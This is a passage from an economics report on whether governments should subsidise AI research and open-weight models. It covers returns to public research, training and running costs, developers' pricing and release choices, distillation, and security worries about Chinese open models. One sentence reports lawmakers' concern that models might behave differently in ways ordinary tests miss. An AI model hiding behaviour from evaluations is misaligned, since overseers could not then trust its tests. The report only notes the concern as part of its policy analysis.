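All these figures count only benefits within one country. De Souza and colleagues used the same history of American budget changes to track productivity in 69 other countries from 1980 to 2019. After an increase in American research funding equal to 1% of federal research capital, foreign productivity rose gradually and was about 1% higher after twelve years. The effect peaked at about 1.8% in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and at 0.7% in the OECD's original members.

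The countries with the least research of their own gained the most, which is surprising if using research takes as much skill as Cohen and Levinthal argued. De Souza and colleagues suggest that these countries benefited by importing machines, medicines and software that used the new research. They may also have had less old equipment to replace, like the countries that adopted mobile phones without building many landlines. People can benefit from a finding even if nobody near them can understand the paper, as long as somebody sells a product that uses it.

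To compare gains at home and abroad, De Souza and colleagues multiplied each group's productivity gain by the size of its economy and summed the results over fifteen years, discounted at 7% a year. The worldwide return on American nondefence research was between 1.8 and 2.2 times the domestic return, depending on which years' figures for economic size they used. The United States therefore captured between 45 and 57% of the benefit. They consider this share an upper limit, partly because their data omit many countries that may also have gained.

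As in the corrosion example, a government that counts only domestic benefits will turn down some worthwhile research. Suppose it captures half the benefit and can choose among five projects that cost $1 billion each:

| Project | Value to the world | Value to the country paying |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| B | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| C | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
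| D | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| E | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion |

The government will fund A and B. Projects C and D would also bring the world more than they cost, so the world loses a net $1 billion without them. Better information would not change the government's decision, because the decision is right for its own taxpayers. An agreement to share costs could change it, and De Souza and colleagues mention the European physics laboratory CERN as a model. They also see a difficulty, because the countries that gain most from American research do little advanced research themselves and so have little to offer in return.

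Benefits to other countries can't fully explain why the United States underfunds research. If nondefence research really returns at least 140% a year at home, the country would gain from doing more of it even if it ignored those benefits. Fieldhouse and Mertens blame politics, because the benefits of research take years to appear and are hard to see, and cutting a research grant annoys fewer voters than cutting a public service. The estimates may also be too high, or the next dollar may return much less than the average one.

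### Applying the averages to AI

None of these studies separates AI research, let alone AI safety research, from other research. Their data end in 2021 or earlier, before large language models came into wide use. Most of the extra nondefence money that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied went to NASA and then to medical research. They warn that averages over 75 years may be a poor guide to the future, since other economists have found that a given amount of research now produces less than it used to.

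Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimates that £1 of civil public research brings £8 of net benefits over the long term, a figure that combines Frontier's 40% with estimates of the private research that follows. DSIT applies the £8 only to large, varied portfolios that represent British public research as a whole, and forbids officials to use it to value a single programme. Returns differ so much between projects that the average is a poor predictor of any one project's return. In a small new field, the next project might do better than average, because nobody has yet funded the best ideas, or worse, because few people know how to do the work.

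Productivity is also the wrong measure for much safety research. Suppose a researcher finds that an AI model would help an attacker shut down a power grid, and the developer fixes the problem. Output is unchanged, so productivity statistics include the researcher's salary but no gain. The same statistics count a discovery that raises output but makes attacks easier as a pure benefit until somebody carries out an attack. DSIT itself lists the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that helps developers strengthen their models' safeguards, among the benefits that its £8 figure excludes.

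Economists can estimate the value of avoided harm only case by case. DSIT cites an evaluation of the British Antarctic Survey, whose long-term monitoring led to the early discovery of the hole in the ozone layer. The discovery saved Britain an estimated £6.1 billion by reducing crop damage and skin cancer. To produce such a figure, economists have to estimate how much damage would have occurred if the hole had gone unnoticed for longer. They could draw on what doctors and farmers already knew about the effects of ultraviolet light. They have no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of the worst accidents that AI safety researchers hope to prevent, or the damage those accidents would cause.

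## How far model weights behave like an information good

A model differs from most scientific findings in what it costs to use and in how its producer makes money, so the average return on public research can't show whether governments should pay for open models. These differences matter for the first two conditions for a subsidy, which are that copying is cheap and use is non-rival, and that the producer captures too little of the value to cover its costs.

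### The cost of training

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, up from less than $1 million a decade earlier. The record cost has risen about tenfold since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, roughly doubling each year. An older analysis by the research group Epoch AI found slightly faster growth, of 2.4 times a year from 2016, and projected that runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

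These figures cover only the hardware and electricity for the final training run, not researchers or experiments. When Epoch AI included those costs for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, staff made up 29 to 49% of the development cost, hardware 47 to 67% and energy 2 to 6%.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final runs of its released models. Among Chinese developers, MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, about 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs. The rest went on trial runs, artificial training data and unreleased models. The first-copy cost of a model may therefore be several times the cost of its final run, though some of the experiments will also help with later models.

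### The cost of running a model

Even a very large finished model is cheap to copy. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) lists the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

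Running Kimi K3 requires many specialised chips. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Moonshot divided much of the network into 896 "experts" and designed it so that each token passes through only 16 of them. The computer therefore uses 104 billion weights per token, about one in 27. But different tokens need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to be ready in the chips' fast memory. vLLM is a program that runs AI models, and its *Kimi K3* instructions include a configuration that spreads the model over 16 chips in two machines. Yotta Labs reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a service with many users.

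Denain and Wu assumed that an hour on an older type of AI chip costs $1.50 to $3. At $3, renting 64 chips all year would cost about $1.7 million, and Kimi K3 runs best on newer chips, which probably cost more. Most people who want to use the model will therefore pay a company that already runs it. Thunder Compute, a cloud provider, gives the usual price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Ignoring the charge for reading, an organisation renting 64 chips at $3 an hour would have to generate more than about 112 billion tokens a year to pay less than $15 per million.

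The supply of chips also limits use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at once. Efficient open models could raise the number to billions. According to Bengio and colleagues, the extra computing that some models do before they answer has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The answers most useful to researchers are therefore often among those that take the most computing to produce.

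### What free weights save

A simple calculation shows how the two costs combine. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run. If *F* is the training cost, *Q* is the number of tokens sold, in millions, and *c* is the running cost per million, then:

average cost per million tokens = *F* / *Q* + *c*

| Tokens sold | Training cost per million | Running cost per million | Average cost per million | Total running cost |
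|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion | $20.00 | $1.00 | $21.00 | $50 million |
| 500 trillion | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $500 million |
| 5,000 trillion | $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $5 billion |

If a government pays for the training and publishes the weights, companies can compete to run the model, and the price should fall towards $1. It can't stay below that unless somebody subsidises the chips. Free weights cut the average cost by two thirds at 500 trillion tokens, but by only a sixth at 5,000 trillion, because running the model then costs five times as much as training it did.

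The best price for using a model is the cost of running it, rather than zero as it was for the radio programme. Suppose that a model costs $1 per million tokens to run, and that customers would buy 500 trillion tokens at $3 per million and 100 trillion more for each dollar off the price. At $1 they would buy 700 trillion. The additional 200 trillion tokens would be worth an average of $2 per million to customers, $1 more than they cost to generate, so society would gain $200 million from the lower price.

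At a price of zero, customers would use another 100 trillion tokens. These would be worth an average of 50 cents per million but cost $1 per million, so society would lose $50 million. The weights, unlike the answers, therefore meet the first condition for a subsidy.

AI developers spend heavily both on research and on running their models for customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

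### How developers charge for closed models

Developers of closed models can exclude people who don't pay because customers buy answers and never receive the weights. This also avoids Arrow's paradox about selling secrets, because someone considering a subscription to Anthropic's Claude can try it and see how good it is without learning how to build it. Anthropic can do this without a patent, as long as it keeps its server secure and can cut off customers who stop paying.

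Companies can earn a great deal in this way. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, according to the research firm Sacra, and together they provided 74% of revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers.

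Anthropic also charges customers far more than it spends on the computing needed to serve them. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and less than a third for serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months at $33.2 billion. Subtracting the third quarter's $17 billion leaves about $16.2 billion for the first half, more than five times the cost of the computing used to serve customers.

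High prices of this kind pay for research, but they also deter some customers. In the example above, the most profitable price for a developer without competitors would be $4.50 per million tokens. The developer would sell 350 trillion tokens and make a profit of $225 million after training costs, so it would need no subsidy. But at a price of $1, customers would use twice as much, and the additional use would be worth about $610 million more than it cost. Developers can reduce this loss by charging different customers different prices. Anthropic, for example, gives discounts in some contracts.

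The more likely market failure for closed weights is underuse, because companies build the models but charge more than it costs to run them. Basic research is more likely to be underproduced, since companies often can't charge for a general finding and so don't fund the work.

### Whether the losses point to underproduction

The large losses that AI companies have reported may not mean that they capture too little of the value of their models. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, accountants record the notes as a larger debt, so the rise in the value of Anthropic's shares increased its reported loss.

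The operating loss, which leaves out such financing effects, was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Nolan reports that Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. The loss also included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that in the first half of the year Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

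OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that developers capture enough value to fund new models. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter. The loss includes pay in shares, but it grew by $3 billion from the first quarter, while revenue grew by only $1 billion. If every developer had results like these for long, investors would presumably stop funding new models.

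So far, investors have been willing to provide money before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) and announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Companies with a promising but unpatentable finding in basic science can't usually raise money on that scale.

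Investors may be overestimating demand. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Associated Press reports that $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months, which is about what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. If demand fell short, the industry would have built too much, which is the opposite of the underinvestment Nelson and Arrow described.

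The losses therefore neither overturn the conclusion about underuse nor prove that companies spend the right amount. A profitable developer ignores benefits to other people when it decides how much to spend, but developers racing each other may spend too much. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for frontier models. Private commitments are so large, though, that a government would struggle to show that a grant to a leading developer had produced a model that would not otherwise exist.

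Smaller markets are different, because underproduction is plausible there. A company that wants to sell worldwide has little reason to spend much on a language with a few million speakers, even if the benefit to them would exceed the cost. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) mentions GPT-SW3, a Swedish model whose developers set out to make up for ChatGPT's poor performance in Nordic languages. In such markets, a modest subsidy could lead to a model that would not otherwise be built.

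### Theft and imitation

Secrecy stops protecting a model's weights once somebody steals them. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights avoids the entire cost of training it, including the failed experiments. But the thief still needs chips to run the model, and a company that openly sold access to stolen weights would risk being sued. Theft therefore threatens a developer's sales less than it might seem, though a foreign government might steal a model for its own use rather than to sell access.

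A rival can also imitate a model without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This works because every answer a developer sells reveals something about how its model responds. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

Imitating a model by training on its answers can be cheap. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, 13 million answers would cost $195,000. By comparison, MiniMax spent about $141 million on computing for research in a year. But the imitator still needs a model capable of learning from the answers, and the copy may do badly on tasks that the imitator's questions didn't cover.

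Followers also learn from publications and rumours, and from simply knowing that something is possible. If these sources save them a lot of experimenting, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research spending than of OpenAI's. The share is 23% at MiniMax, 12% at Z.ai and 10% at OpenAI, so MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when Denain and Wu leave out the final runs for its Hailuo models, but that figure is too low because they still count the research behind those models in its spending. With three companies and such uncertain estimates, the comparison can't show how much imitation saves.

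Prices are another test of how far model weights behave like an information good. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a price war with Chinese competitors. Discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That is small beside its quarterly sales, which still grew 47% to $17 billion. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

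Competition of this kind reduces underuse, because lower prices let more people use the models, but it worsens underproduction by leaving developers less money to train the next one. If imitators could match a new model within days at almost no cost, developers of closed models would face the same problem as companies that do basic research, and underproduction would become the greater worry. Evidence from 2026 suggests that leading developers still have enough time to charge for their models before imitators catch up.

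### How quickly weights go out of date

That time is short, because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind. Open models replace each other just as quickly. Kimi K3 led the open-weight models on an independent index after its release in late July, and Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about a hundred days later.

A developer therefore has to recover its costs quickly. Suppose the model in the example would sell 500 trillion tokens a year, but customers move to a better one after three months. The model then sells only 125 trillion, so the training cost is $8 per million tokens rather than $2, and the average cost rises from $3 to $9. The short life of a model is one reason developers charge so much more than the running cost, and why a slightly longer lead can be worth a lot to them.

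Scientific findings usually last much longer than model weights, which is why economists follow the effects of research funding for fifteen years. The results of a corrosion study remain true after someone publishes a better one, and engineers can use both. A government-funded frontier model would lose most of its commercial value before many companies had finished building products around it. To keep an open model at the frontier, the government would have to pay for a new one every few months, at a cost that has been doubling each year.

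Weights don't wear out. A hospital that has adapted an open model to its own records can keep using it indefinitely, and a researcher can repeat an old experiment on the same model. For such purposes, a government could pay for a model some months behind the frontier, and might save money by using methods that leading developers had already tested. These methods also outlast any particular set of weights, because developers can use them to train many later models. A published training method is therefore much closer than a file of weights to Nelson's idea of a basic finding.

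### Quasi-public goods

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call large language models "quasi-public goods". They argue that a model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost, while its developer decides how far to exclude those who don't pay. In their theory, a company restricts access until the immediate profit from restricting it a little more equals what it would lose in future users, technology and reputation. Because the company ignores benefits to everyone else, it restricts access more than is best for society.

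To compare actual models, they built an index from three measures, each on a scale on which 1 is the most public:

index = (non-rivalry + non-excludability + net externalities) / 3

Non-rivalry reflects how much capacity a service has relative to its number of users. Non-excludability depends on the licence, the price and how people get access. Net externalities are benefits to third parties, for which they used downloads and academic citations, minus harms such as misuse and environmental damage. They applied the index to five families of models, using data from 2022 to 2024:

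| Model | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net externalities | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (open-weight) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen (open-weight) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude (closed) | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini (closed) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT (closed) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

The theory is more useful than the scores because it treats excludability as a company's choice, which explains how two files of the same kind can be different categories of good. Zhang and Zhang also tracked OpenAI's models over time and found that the index fell from 0.86 for GPT-2, whose weights are public, to 0.37 for GPT-4, whose weights are secret. The physical nature of weights hadn't changed, but by GPT-4 OpenAI had a product worth charging for.

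The scores for non-rivalry make little sense, however. Qwen scores 0.30 and Claude 0.98, although anyone can copy Qwen and run it without slowing down anybody else. Zhang and Zhang counted either monthly users or downloads as a load on the model, but people who download a model provide their own chips. Zhang and Zhang also credit Llama's first place mainly to its net externalities, but Qwen scores higher on that measure. Llama leads only because of its non-rivalry score, and without that measure Qwen would come first by 0.80 to 0.65.

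The claim that companies are always too closed also assumes that openness does not directly affect harm. In the theory, benefits to third parties grow when a company opens its model, but harms depend on how many people use the model and on the company's market share. If publishing weights makes misuse easier, the best level of openness could be lower than the one a company chooses.

### Why weights alone may not be enough

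Tan and colleagues agree that AI models could be public goods but deny that publishing weights is enough to make them so. Software libraries will usually run on an ordinary computer, but a large model's weights are useless to most people without expensive chips, engineers to keep the model working, further training to suit it to its users, and tools that connect it to other software. Companies often keep the further training and the tools secret.

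They compare frontier models with a lighthouse that charges passing ships. Its light is non-rival, but somebody has to collect money to keep it burning. They also imagine a library whose books are a public good, free to everyone, but which is so large that readers must pay for a guide's time, which is not a public good. Economists call such mixtures impure public goods. The library comparison fits Kimi K3 well, since anyone may have the 1.56-terabyte file but almost everyone will pay somebody else to run it.

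Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for running and adapting open models as well as training them, and want public institutions to host them. They consider the objection that commercial hosts already run open models at affordable prices, and reply that hosts can change their terms and that companies such as Meta, which makes Llama, can stop releasing models. The second risk is real, but it concerns future models. Once a company has published weights under a permissive licence, a host that raises its prices can lose customers to any other company with enough chips. Anybody can now use Kimi K3 for a few dollars, so the barrier for ordinary users is much lower than the price of the hardware suggests.

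Their proposal also needs support beyond the public-goods argument. That argument applies to the model file, which costs almost nothing to copy, but not to the chips, which are rival and which companies already rent out for profit. Tan and colleagues note that cheaper running costs would benefit Meta and the businesses that build products on open models. A government might still pay for poor people or small organisations to use AI, as it might pay for their electricity, but the reason would be fairness.

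The economic case for spending public money on running models is stronger when their use produces knowledge that others can share. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States lets researchers examine and alter the internal workings of open models without buying their own hardware. A researcher who discovers why a model makes a certain kind of mistake can publish the result for every developer to use, whereas a company using the same chips to answer customers' emails would keep most of the benefit.

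## Why some companies release weights without a subsidy

Alibaba, Moonshot AI and several other companies have spent heavily on training AI models and then let anyone download the weights for free. A government that wants more open models needs to know why, because subsidising a release that would have happened anyway produces no additional open models.

The payment that would persuade a company to open a finished model depends on two amounts:

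payment needed = closed profit − private return from opening

Closed profit is what a company would earn by keeping the weights secret and selling access. The private return from opening is what it would gain by publishing them, including sales of other products and of later models. If a company expects $100 million from keeping a model closed and $70 million from opening it, it needs a $30 million subsidy to release the weights. If it expects $110 million from opening, it needs no subsidy, and a grant would only add to its profits.

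Both amounts leave out the cost of training, which the company has already paid, but that cost matters for a model that does not exist yet. If training would cost $120 million, neither option would cover it, and the government would have to pay $50 million to get an open model built.

### How companies gain from free weights

A company can profit from a free product by selling a complement, something people buy alongside it. Free weights increase sales of the computing needed to run them, just as cheap cars increase sales of petrol. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. The chipmaker Nvidia gains from almost any popular open model, since whoever runs it needs chips. According to the investor newsletter A Letter a Day, Nvidia is investing $26 billion in research and development on open-weight models.

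The return from releasing weights depends on the size of the company's complementary business. Jamison and Yu's *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026) summarises a theoretical paper by Leisten, *Open (?) AI* (2025). In Leisten's model, a developer either sells access to a closed AI model or gives the AI model away and sells a service that goes with it. Giving it away can pay if the service is profitable enough and outside developers build applications that increase demand for the service.

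Suppose a cloud company would earn $100 million from a closed model. If it opens the model, competing hosts cut its profit from running the model to $20 million, but new users bring it $50 million from other cloud services. It would earn $30 million less than if it kept the model closed, so it would need a subsidy to release it. A company that could earn $100 million from those other services would release the same model without a subsidy.

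A free model can also weaken a rival that sells a similar one. When models become cheap, a company that depends on selling them has to cut its prices, while one that earns its money from advertising or chips loses little. This works only if the free model is a close substitute, which early open models were not. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on sets of four tests, with the best result of each period set to 100. Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the releasing company's gain is its rival's loss, as with business stealing in research, so a release can be worth more to the company than to society.

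Outside developers who adapt an open model also produce training examples, report faults and discover what customers want. The model's owner uses what they have learned to train its next model, whereas volunteers who work on open-source software such as Linux improve the product itself. *Open (for Business)* (2023) criticises this practice, arguing that large companies benefit from outsiders' free labour while setting the standards of development themselves.

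Finally, free weights can attract users to a company's later models, which may not be free. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), released with its gpt-oss models, describes a "powerful network effect" when many developers use and improve the same tools. It also argues that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow.

These motives can disappear. In 2024 Meta said it released its Llama models openly because selling access to models was not its business. But in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an interface for other software, without downloadable weights (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025, revised November 2026). A government that relies on private motives to supply open models depends on business plans that may last for only a few models.

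### Short-run and long-run gains

Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much of the gain from openness comes immediately and how much comes later. They used monthly data from the model-sharing website Hugging Face, from July 2023 to October 2025, on how many developers built on each of 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They also gave each model an openness score between 0 and 1, the average of six marks for its weights, licence, training data, architecture, ease of adaptation and ease of running.

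In this theory, owners first decide how open to make their models, and developers then choose which one to build on. A more open model attracts more developers in the short run. Those developers generate knowledge that improves the owner's next model, which attracts more users in the long run. Openness also has drawbacks, such as making it easier for rivals to imitate the model.

Jamison and Yu estimated that the short-run benefits cover less than half of these costs, and concluded that long-run gains explain why companies are as open as they are. In their data, a hundred more outside developers was associated with the owner's next model scoring about 0.05 higher on a quality scale where models averaged about 0.25. Short-run gains were clearly positive only for Qwen, and were indistinguishable from zero for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral.

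The estimate is indirect because Jamison and Yu had no figures for what openness cost or earned each company. They inferred the cost from the companies' choices, assuming that each had picked the most profitable level of openness. The estimated long-run gain is therefore partly the amount needed to make those choices look profitable, and it could include other motives, such as hurting a rival or pleasing a government. Changing one starting assumption greatly changed the size of the estimates, though long-run gains remained the larger part.

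Every model in the data has downloadable weights, so the differences in openness come from licences, documentation and similar features. The study therefore can't show how much money would persuade a company such as Anthropic to publish weights it now keeps secret.

If the conclusion is right, many releases need no subsidy even though they lose money at first, because investors who expect a later gain will accept an early loss. An official who looked only at this year's accounts would overestimate the subsidy needed.

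### Why leaders keep their models closed

Habibi found in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) that the further a model is ahead of its rivals, the less likely its owner is to publish the weights. Large technology companies were more likely than others to publish, which fits the idea that they have more complements to sell. Habibi explains the decision as a choice between selling access for immediate income and publishing the weights so that outsiders can help speed up technical progress. Income from selling access is highest when customers can't get anything as good elsewhere.

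Openness may also attract fewer extra users to a very good model. In Jamison and Yu's estimates, the effect of openness on a model's share of developers (in logarithms) is:

6.453 − 14.923 × quality

At the median quality of 0.169, the effect is about 3.9, so more openness brings more developers. The effect falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43 and is negative for the best models in the data, which reached 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that this is because many developers can run only small models on their own machines, so they gain less from being able to download a large one.

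A leading developer makes a large profit by keeping its weights closed and may earn little by releasing them, so the subsidy needed to compensate it would be very large. If Anthropic published its weights and its quarterly profit fell by only a tenth of its $17 billion quarterly revenue, the government would have to pay it $1.7 billion every quarter.

### How a developer chooses its price and openness together

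Xu and colleagues built a theoretical model of how competition affects openness. In it, a customer pays a developer for access to an AI model and uses it to build an application, such as a coding assistant. Later, a rival developer offers its own model. The first developer chooses whether to charge a high or low fee and how open to make its model. Openness covers anything that makes the model easier to adapt, from documentation to downloadable weights.

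Openness encourages the customer to use the model more, but published tools and technical details also make it easier to adapt the rival's model. Experience works in the other direction. A customer that has used one model a great deal knows how to get good results from it and would lose some of that advantage by switching. When both developers offer the same terms later, the customer stays if

*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

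Here *Q* is the effort the customer has put into its application, *k* is how much the resulting experience helps it with the same model, and *η* is the first developer's openness. A low fee encourages effort, so it helps the first developer keep the customer.

The next table applies the theory to one of Xu and colleagues' examples, where the fee is either 0.50 or 2.50 and openness can't exceed 1.50.

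| Value of experience (*k*) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.50 | 1.50 | Switches to the rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.50 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.50 | 1.41 | Stays |

If the customer's experience is worth little, the developer can't profitably keep the customer, so it opens the model fully and charges the high fee until the customer leaves. If experience is worth more, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If experience is worth the most, the developer cuts the fee so that the customer builds up a lot of it, which lets the developer keep the customer without restricting openness.

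A law requiring full openness would change nothing in the first case and would benefit society in the second. In the third, it would raise openness only from 1.41 to 1.50, but that would be enough to make the customer leave later. The developer would then have no reason to charge the low fee and would raise it to 2.50. The customer would put 42% less effort into its application at first and only 4% more later, leaving society worse off. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. With these numbers it is rare, occurring only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they consider.

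Subsidies can also backfire. In another of their examples, the fees are 0.80 and 2.50, and the government pays the customer 0.50 for each unit of use. When *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187, the subsidy makes the developer switch from the low fee to the high one and become less open. The customer then pays 2.00 after the subsidy, compared with 0.80 without it. But when *k* is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the same subsidy makes the developer more open.

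Nobody has measured *k* for real companies, and the theory assumes that the quality of the underlying models doesn't change. Still, the theory gives a government that wants open weights a reason to pay for the release itself, because a subsidy for using a model leaves the developer free to decide what to charge and how much to publish.

### Who releases weights, and how far behind they are

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Lambert's list of the main releases begins with Meta and the French company Mistral in 2023. From January 2025 to August 2026, every model on the list comes from a Chinese company (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai) except OpenAI's gpt-oss. Amazon has since published an open-weight model, Ergo. On December 3, 2026, Raschka placed Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

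Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how open models perform on new problems.

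This pattern fits Habibi's finding, since the leaders mostly sell access and companies a few months behind give their weights away. Many of the followers' releases need no subsidy. Getting a leader to release its weights would take a large subsidy, and the public would get an open model of that standard a few months sooner, provided that the followers keep publishing.

A flat grant would pay some companies for releases they would have made anyway. Suppose four companies would need subsidies of $0, $0, $30 million and $60 million to publish their models' weights. If a government offers $30 million to any company that does so, three will accept, and the government will spend $90 million to get one additional release.

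### The open letter of July 2026

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft, a group of companies and organisations urged American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. They argued that open weights strengthen competition, protect customers from depending on one supplier, and let organisations use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task.

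Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would gain most from restrictions on open models, were missing. The list has since grown to more than 250 names, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Signing does not commit a company to publishing the weights of its best models.

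Many of the signatories sell complements to open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI run open models for customers. Others, such as DoorDash, use models in their own products and want them to be cheap. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in start-ups that build on other companies' models. These interests suggest that the industry as a whole could pay for a good deal of open development, though they don't make the signatories' arguments wrong. But each company would prefer another to pay, as with Nelson's joint research laboratories. Nvidia is less affected than most because it sells so many of the chips that it can expect a large share of the benefit.

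The signatories asked for better access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They did not ask the government to pay companies for publishing weights. Funding datasets and tools fits the public-goods argument better than paying a company that already profits from open release.

### The national-security case for a subsidy

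American companies have begun to depend on Chinese open models, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen found that businesses choose these models because they are well priced, perform close to the frontier and can be customised, and that no American open model offers the same combination.

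IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what companies told the investigators. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

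Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so the developers earned no direct return from these two users, which is a clear example of a spillover. The chairmen concluded that China distributes open weights, with the support of state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. If so, some of the free models now in use are already subsidised, and their release is weaker evidence that releasing weights is profitable without a subsidy.

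Garbarino and Moolenaar compared American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models to the spread of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE through American telephone networks. They warned that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees acknowledged that running the weights on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. They were still concerned, among other things, that the models might behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. They recommended a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt.

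The security case differs from the public-goods case, and the two can support opposite conclusions. In the public-goods case, a free model benefits its users wherever it comes from. Since anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an American model of the same quality would add little except competition and variety. For someone worried about dependence on China, Kimi's popularity is the reason to pay for a replacement. If Moonshot, which develops Kimi, were a Canadian company, most of the security case would disappear, but the public-goods case for another open model would not change.

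The security case also doesn't always require openness. A cheap closed model from an American company would serve some of the businesses now using Chinese models, though not those that need to change the weights or keep data on their own machines.

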